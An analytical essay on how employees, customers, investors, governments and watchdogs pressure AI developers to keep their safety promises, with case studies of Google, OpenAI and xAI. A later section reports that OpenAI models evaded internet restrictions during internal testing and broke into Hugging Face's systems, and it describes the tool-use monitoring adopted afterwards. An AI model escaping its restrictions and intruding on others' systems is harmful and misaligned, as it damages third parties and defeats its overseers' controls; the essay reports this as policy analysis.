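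Competition affects how hard a promise is to keep. Rees noted that the nuclear programme involved few companies and that government regulation had reduced competition between them, so an operator that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper one. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard. A developer that delays alone falls behind, but it loses much less ground if its rivals delay too. Campaigners might therefore get further by asking all the leading developers for the same delay than by pressing the most sympathetic one, provided that each company could verify that the others had stopped. A trade association could not easily police such an agreement, because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective promise.

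## Pressure through employees, customers, investors and foreign governments

Criticism has tended to work when someone else could penalize the target for refusing the critics' demands. American courts and attorneys general now have some power to penalize developers over their safety frameworks, but activists have also sought help from the developers' employees, customers and investors, and from foreign governments.

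### Employees

Employees can make exposure more likely by telling outsiders about models that nobody else can see. They can also increase the developer's loss after exposure by withholding their work, since a frontier developer would struggle to replace them.

Employees showed their power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft promised a job to anyone who did, and Altman was back within five days. Fortune (2023) attributed his return to the threat of a brain drain. But the staff used their power to defeat a board whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

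In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The same week, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused anyway. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares and released most of them from the promise.

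In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

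The best-documented recent success concerned a political donation rather than a safety framework. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports politicians friendly to the AI industry, and had announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he was giving as a private citizen.

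*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for staff on 1 June 2026. The company then published the post, which said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this at the end of September.

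In July, OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Their pledge was less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman kept, and it came after he had changed his mind, so it can't have persuaded him. His own message suggests that discontent inside the company did. Giving in was also easy, since it saved him $25 million and didn't delay any of OpenAI's products.

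Employees who want a developer to hold back a model are asking for much more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

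Six days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing releases of new advanced models. Pressure from his staff may have contributed, but executives had the same test results and could have decided to pause without it. Mills's sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The sources described an argument, which is a weaker form of pressure than the mass resignation OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

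Individual resignations carry less weight. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. A researcher who leaves can speak more freely, but won't see the next model and has no work left to withhold.

### Customers

Consumers can easily leave an AI developer. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of card payments by 174 million people. The four providers it covered, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, kept only 20% to 45% of their paying subscribers for a year, and customers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes.

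A boycott tested customer pressure in February 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and lost its contract. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, and users began urging one another to cancel ChatGPT. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they shared guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

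The effect was immediate. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a 775% jump in one-star reviews in Apple's App Store. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, though Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) cautioned that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

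The QuitGPT campaign had done OpenAI no obvious lasting damage by the summer. It was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and concerned with OpenAI's power and influence. But TechSpot reported the same month that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly app users (*ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) did report a loss of market share, but the rival it singled out was Google's Gemini, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute.

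A rough calculation shows why OpenAI could afford the boycott. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so campaigners would need about 833,000 subscribers to leave for a full year to cancel out a $200 million contract. The real number is higher, because at the retention rates in the Harvard study more than half of those people would have left within a year anyway. OpenAI did make a smaller concession. Altman first argued that the agreement already contained the protections Anthropic had wanted, then said within days that the company would add clearer wording against domestic surveillance.

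Weapons and surveillance also make a far better story than a late system card. Nobody has organised a comparable boycott over a clause in a safety framework, and the Harvard study suggests that such a boycott would also struggle because switching between services spikes when a company releases a major new model. A developer that keeps a promise to delay a release may therefore lose customers to a rival, and breaking the promise may win back those who left in protest.

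The Pentagon, also a customer, wanted Anthropic to weaken its safeguards. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk to national security", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months. Anthropic kept its limits, and consumers rewarded it. But the Pentagon had put far more material pressure on Anthropic to loosen those limits than any activist had applied to tighten them.

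### Investors

Investors can withhold funding, sell their shares or vote against management. Activists gained easier access to Anthropic's investors on 19 November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration document, called an S-1, that describes the risks to its business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

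Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves, because investors who knew about a risk will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus on those. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

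Safety warnings didn't put buyers off Anthropic's shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on their first day while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nine days before the listing, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, and one day before it, critics had published a statement calling the company unsafe. One day's trading is weak evidence, since new shares often rise at first, but investors may have welcomed the news about the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that improves itself. On that reading, the capability that triggers extra safeguards under the company's policy is also what it is selling to shareholders.

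Shareholders who did object would have little control. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share and, together with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it doesn't need shareholders' goodwill immediately, but it may later because it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

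For now, investors help activists mainly by giving the company a reason to disclose information. In the amended S-1 that contained the news about the threshold, the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Within days, four American non-profits quoted that warning in a lawsuit against five developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

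### Foreign governments

American campaigners have reason to try the boomerang pattern and look for allies abroad, since Trump opposes federal legislation.

The closest thing to a test came from Britain. On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments by publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. They asked Google to publish such reports on a fixed timetable, name the outside bodies that test its models, and count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google had labelled the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and the parliamentarians wanted to stop such labels from delaying reports.

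Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

The campaign only partly followed the boomerang pattern. British activists approached their own legislators, who criticised the local subsidiary of an American company. The legislators had a good claim to be heard, because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where Google made its promises. But they signed as individuals, and only about 4% of legislators did so. For the pattern to be complete, British ministers would have had to take up the complaint and attach a consequence to it.

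Ministers had reasons not to, since the government had put off its own AI bill and was courting American technology companies. Less than three weeks after the letter, Google announced a £5 billion investment in Britain. Britain, the foreign government in this case, wanted something from the target, whereas at Helsinki the target, Moscow, wanted something from the foreign governments that took up the dissidents' cause. The European Union would be a stronger ally because it has binding rules for general-purpose AI models and developers would be reluctant to lose access to its market.

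### The network's reach and its ties to developers

In the United States, the network is fairly dense and is broadening. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit include the Alliance for Secure AI, the long-established consumer group Public Citizen, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. A child-safety group has members and sympathisers who may never have read a safety framework. It can also point to identifiable victims, which Keck and Sikkink thought a campaign needed and warnings about future models usually lack.

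The network is weaker abroad. SaferAI is based in France and PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but the most powerful means of pressure are American. All four plaintiffs are American organisations, and American law bars foreigners from contributing to elections, so campaigners elsewhere can't take part in election spending, one of the network's most expensive activities.

Outside advocates have almost no leverage over Chinese developers. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, which meant promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that the company still had none. This gap is as clear as any at an American company, and anyone can check it. But independent groups in China have little freedom to campaign, and foreign groups have little access to officials there. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so their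 makers would lose less revenue from a boycott. American developers can use this to argue that outside pressure slows only the companies that respond to it.

Even at home, the critics have close ties to the companies they criticise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A competitor that does badly in the institute's index can point out that an investor in Anthropic, the top-ranked company, co-founded the institute. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

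These ties do not prove bias. The institute used an outside panel, which criticised Anthropic at length, and it campaigns for a ban on the kind of system Anthropic is trying to build. Personal connections also give the network people who know what is happening inside developers, and Keck and Sikkink considered such people essential. The shared funding is more worrying. If many groups depend on a few donors, the network takes on those donors' blind spots, and a donor who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in how hard the groups press it. Readers can allow for this only if the groups disclose who funds them.

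### Reformers and those who want development stopped

Some critics of AI developers want them to keep their promises, and others want them to stop building more powerful systems. The first group can count it as a success when a company publishes an overdue report or runs a test it had skipped. Critics who think the next generation of models is unacceptably dangerous would say that the company has met a procedural requirement while still heading for disaster. Praising its compliance may even make matters worse by reassuring people, as Responsible Care once did.

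Accountability politics suits the reformers better than it suits those who want a halt, because it holds a company to standards the company chose, and no major developer has promised to stop altogether. Those who want a halt can quote the conditional promises to pause, but otherwise they have to argue that the promises are inadequate. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit make that argument, quoting the companies' warnings about catastrophe at length and concluding that "Defendants must be stopped."

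In practice the two camps overlap. PauseAI wants development halted, yet the letter it organised in Britain asked for reports to be published on time, which any reformer could support. The cage-free egg campaigns benefited because some groups negotiated while others threatened. AI campaigns could benefit in the same way, provided that the groups don't spend their energy attacking each other, as advocates of voluntary principles and advocates of a binding treaty did over business and human rights.

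### Subpoenas to critics

Developers can also put pressure on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on at least seven non-profits, including the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that supported SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI sought information about the groups' funding and, in Encode's case, its communications about SB 53.

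OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Kwon explained that several organisations had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. It had some reason to ask, since Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Encode and the Midas Project said they had taken no money from him, and his lawsuit doesn't obviously explain a request for messages about a state bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

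Unlike a large developer, a small watchdog may not have the money and lawyers needed to reply to a subpoena. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. These groups continued their advocacy despite the pressure. The Midas Project later challenged Google over Deep Think, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, is part of the legal team bringing the November lawsuit.

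### The rival super PACs

Leading the Future tried to influence the politicians on whom the network relies. It began with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It supported letting federal law override state AI laws even without an equivalent national standard, which could have ended SB 53's legal control over the frameworks.

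The super PAC's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. It spent $8.2 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and he lost. Other candidates may have taken that as a warning. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Bores's defeat did not give the nomination to an opponent of regulation.

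Association with the super PAC also became a liability. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged party leaders to refuse its money. Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted his donation. By mid-October the group had reported no new donations for the latest quarter, though it and its affiliates still had over $20 million. It had even spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

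Pro-safety super PACs were growing. In October the Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and a newcomer, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a group supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Hashim and Irwin describe a safety coalition willing to outspend its opponents, but the sums they list don't show that it did, since the total barely exceeds what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone.

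Public First also has Anthropic's backing. Anthropic supports more regulation than Leading the Future does, and its money may help elect legislators who would make safety frameworks harder to ignore. But those legislators would also have to judge Anthropic when it broke or weakened its promises, and the company would have helped fund some of their campaigns.

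## How AI developers have responded when a gap was exposed

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often AI developers act on the problems that outsiders find. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers found no public record of a fix for most of the serious problems in those reports.

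The researchers began with 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They kept a finding if it was unfavourable, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. That left 211, or about one in five. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

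For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly and said explicitly what prompted it. Only 25 findings had such a response, leaving 154 (86%) without one.

The researchers also documented that policymakers had taken up the findings for 40 of the 211, with binding action in only one case. Developers therefore faced criticism that almost never came with a penalty. In the research on human rights campaigns, such criticism did little until a stronger party joined in.

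### Why an undocumented response may still be a response

The 86% is the share of cases in which the public can't see a fix, and developers may have fixed some of these without saying so. Suppose a university team reports a way past a model's safeguards, and the developer blocks it within a week but mentions only "safety improvements" in its release notes. Under the study's definition, the developer has not responded. It may have good reasons for saying so little. Describing the repair could help the next attacker, and crediting a critic means admitting the flaw, an admission a plaintiff could later quote.

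OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessments help inform the company's deployment decisions. That may well be true, but the statement is too general to match to a particular finding, so it wouldn't count either.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, has the same limitation. It acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do because it relied on public documents, and it suggests surveys and interviews to learn more. It also warns against overestimating, since a company that acknowledges a risk hasn't necessarily done anything effective about it. Some of the 25 documented responses in the Belfer Center's study may also have worked badly.

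Casper and his colleagues conclude that there is little public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a problem for accountability politics even if developers fix many flaws in private. A campaigner who can't see a repair can't tell whether the company kept its promise or cite the repair when asking a competitor to do the same.

The headline figures also don't show whether publicity makes developers more likely to respond. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies that critics had named with similar companies they hadn't. An older study of facial-analysis software came close to this comparison.

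### A public audit of facial analysis

*Gender Shades*, an audit published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested how well commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. All three programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but they got between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women wrong.

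Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
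| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The study doesn't quite show that companies named in an audit improve more than companies that aren't, though people often cite it as evidence of this. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. But the three named companies clearly got better, while Amazon and Kairos still had error rates like those the first audit had exposed at the named companies. The audit is the most likely reason for the difference.

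Conditions were also unusually good for the critics. The companies could reduce the errors by training on more varied photographs, without holding back a product or giving up a market. The audit gave each company a number to improve and a comparison with its rivals. Critics who accuse a developer of breaking a safety promise rarely have such a simple measure. Three cases from 2025 show how developers respond when the complaint is about a missing document.

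### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised at least three times to report on its models' safety, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. In the White House commitments of July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the current state of the art, including the results of safety tests. It accepted a similar duty in a G7 code of conduct that October. At Seoul in May 2024, it also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess its models' risks. The full Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after a release (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

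Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information on safety testing. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, an early newsletter report, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

Google first said a report was coming. Then, on 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company hadn't published one because it considered the release "experimental". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a dated chronology by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the later British letter, records this. The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune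 that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The first version of the model card didn't mention external testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. In April, it had avoided Fortune's questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google answered on 29 August, the day the sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a company statement that the institute and other outside testers check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

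Critics deserve more credit for some of these changes than for others. Google would probably have published a model card anyway, since it had told Fortune on 2 April that one was coming, although the complaints may have hurried it. Google also released a longer report in late June, but it had already scheduled that report, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), for after the models' general release. The disclosures about outside testers are better evidence of the critics' influence, because critics had complained about that specific omission and Google filled it in gradually as the complaints continued.

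The parliamentarians had also asked for exact testing dates and a fixed timetable for future reports. Google's statement to Fortune offered neither. Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but SB 53 was already in force, so that release can't show whether the criticism had changed Google's practices.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025, while Google's model card was still missing, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. It advertised the model as better than some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. When reporters asked about the missing card, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch by the next day that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", and the company seemed to have no plans to publish a card, according to AllSides (2025).

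OpenAI had a fairly good defence based on the wording of the pledges. The White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the current frontier. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. A critic could reply that a model needn't be the best available to be dangerous, and that people who build products on it want to know how it behaves. Those are good reasons to publish a system card, but they don't show that OpenAI had promised one.

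OpenAI had behaved differently earlier that year with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Nolan and Kahn write that it published the system card weeks after releasing the tool. The company may have been more willing to publish a late system card when it accepted that one was due, though two releases are too few to establish a pattern.

In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, giving the model a much larger audience. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* mentioned the criticism of the earlier release. On the same day, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it publishes results from its own tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements. The timing suggests that the complaints had some effect. But OpenAI presented the page as a general step towards openness, and the company can omit results without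 breaking any promise.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's promise was easier to check because it came with a date. The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

On that day, xAI (2025) published a document labelled a draft. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it excluded every version of Grok, xAI's model, already in use or development. xAI said it planned to release an updated document within three months.

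Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of a tracker that compared all sixteen signatories' actions with their promises. It found that most, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one component. xAI's own three-month deadline passed in May without a new version. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that in July the company released a new flagship model without a system card.

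The full framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one it had agreed to at Seoul. The new version covered existing models. Besides the limit on dishonesty, it required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI measures this with an internal test it built with SecureBio, so outsiders can't repeat it.

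A week after publishing the framework, xAI released the coding model that exceeded the dishonesty limit. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, one point below the limit. xAI may have worked to lower the score, or the limit may have been so lenient that the model met it by chance.

The Midas Project and the press had kept public attention on the missing framework, but xAI also had legal reasons to write one. In July 2025 the company said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's rules for such models began to apply on 2 August, less than three weeks before the framework appeared. The next version (xAI, 2025) came out two days before SB 53 took effect and includes a statement that it complies with that law. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) promises a full assessment of "systemic risk", a term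 from EU legislation, at least once a year.

The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Mistral, which the Midas Project had criticised alongside xAI, still got an F for its safety framework in the institute's 2026 index. Criticism alone therefore can't explain why xAI acted. The law probably influenced when xAI published more than criticism did, and perhaps also whether it published at all.

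### How far the three cases went

Keck and Sikkink's five stages of influence help to separate what critics achieved in each case.

| Stage | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | xAI, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Reached: the press and sixty parliamentarians took it up | Reached: the press covered it | Reached: a public tracker and the press covered it |
| Stated position | Unchanged: Google said it was keeping its promises | Unchanged: OpenAI said no card was due | Partly reached: xAI promised an update by May |
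| Procedure | Partly reached: Google began to mention outside testers | Possibly reached: OpenAI opened a page for test results | Reached on paper: staff could report breaches anonymously |
| Policy | Not reached: no fixed timetable | Not reached: no new rule on system cards | Reached: a full framework in August 2025 |
| Behaviour | Partly reached: a late card, then one tester's name | Not reached: no system card | Doubtful: a model over the limit within a week |

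The companies didn't go through the stages in order. Google changed some of its behaviour but denied doing anything wrong and adopted no new policy. xAI adopted a policy and then released a model that appeared to break it. Google's reaction may be more useful to campaigners, since the public got the document. But a company that hasn't changed its rules can publish late again with its next model.

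All three companies also disputed what the promise covered. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and xAI said its limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

OpenAI used a similar defence in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz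 and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

A developer can easily claim that a commitment doesn't cover a particular model, and evidence about the model can't easily refute that claim. Everyone agreed that GPT-4.1 had no system card, but critics had no agreed definition of a "frontier model" to appeal to, and no one had the authority to supply one. Campaigners would do better to get such terms settled before the next release, as British parliamentarians tried to do when they asked Google to define "deployment".

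When OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model, it implied that a frontier model would need one. This resembles the self-entrapment that Risse, Ropp and Sikkink described in governments. OpenAI would now find it harder to release its most capable model without a card, because critics could quote its own argument.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Most of the promises in these cases would have required little sacrifice to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI appeared to keep one that required a lot. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had judged its unreleased model Astra to present a Critical cybersecurity risk, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

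OpenAI's own posts confirm the pause but give a more complicated account of it. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

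Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check its safeguards.

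OpenAI said it slowed down because of preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore too simple to say that OpenAI stopped a training run because of a Critical rating. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rating was still provisional in August but definite by the time OpenAI released Astra in September.

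Some of the restrictions also came before the rating. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, the day it announced its assessment, OpenAI added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. The earlier rules had covered only training and evaluations. The timing makes the framework a likely reason for the change.

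OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored, and said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If monitors can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity. Even so, some training of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements, and OpenAI released the model about a month after announcing the assessment. A developer has much less reason to break its promise if it expects a delay of weeks than if it can't tell when the delay will end.

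Outside pressure played no obvious part in starting the pause. No watchdog had caught OpenAI ignoring the threshold. Outsiders could hardly have discovered Astra's capabilities first, because they couldn't use the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues, about the Hugging Face incident, that evaluators who test models from outside before release learn little about the risks inside a company. METR investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents involved, but only after the agents had done the damage.

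OpenAI has given slightly different explanations of the Hugging Face incident's role in its new safeguards. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes Mia Glaese, whom it describes as OpenAI's head of research, as saying that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". The statements are compatible if OpenAI had already planned some of the work and sped it up after the incident, and on either account the incident did more to bring about the changes than outside campaigning did.

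The accident did give OpenAI's critics an audience, though. A news report from 10 August, reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), describes a wave of concern about security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and says members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the increased scrutiny of developers. OpenAI therefore had good reason to show that it could restrain itself. But its post of 18 August doesn't mention lawmakers or critics, and the timing would look the same if the company had acted only out of alarm at its own models.

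### Crediting a change to outside pressure

A published promise can influence a company before anyone complains. OpenAI's managers knew that outsiders had read the clause about Critical capabilities and would notice if the company ignored it. If that knowledge helped cause the pause, outside pressure worked even though there was no accusation or correction to record. A study that counts responses to published findings, like the Belfer Center's, would miss this effect. Campaigners should be careful with this argument, though, because they could use it to claim credit for anything a developer does right.

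Companies' own explanations can't establish whether outside pressure caused a change. A developer that admits to giving in invites more campaigns, so it has reason to describe a concession as something it had always planned, and that description may be true. Google's schedule for its longer report on Gemini 2.5, for example, looks like an excuse only to someone who already thinks the company was stalling.

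A campaign probably mattered if the company did the particular thing that critics had asked for, did it soon afterwards, and had no legal deadline or accident to explain the timing. Google's disclosures about its outside testers fit this description fairly well. The xAI framework is a weaker case because European rules may explain its timing. Comparisons between companies also help, and the facial-analysis study would have been even stronger if the first audit had tested Amazon and Kairos without naming them. Monitors of AI developers could test several companies' models, publish some results immediately and others a few months later, and see which companies had fixed the problem in the meantime. They would have to exclude any flaw too dangerous to leave unreported.

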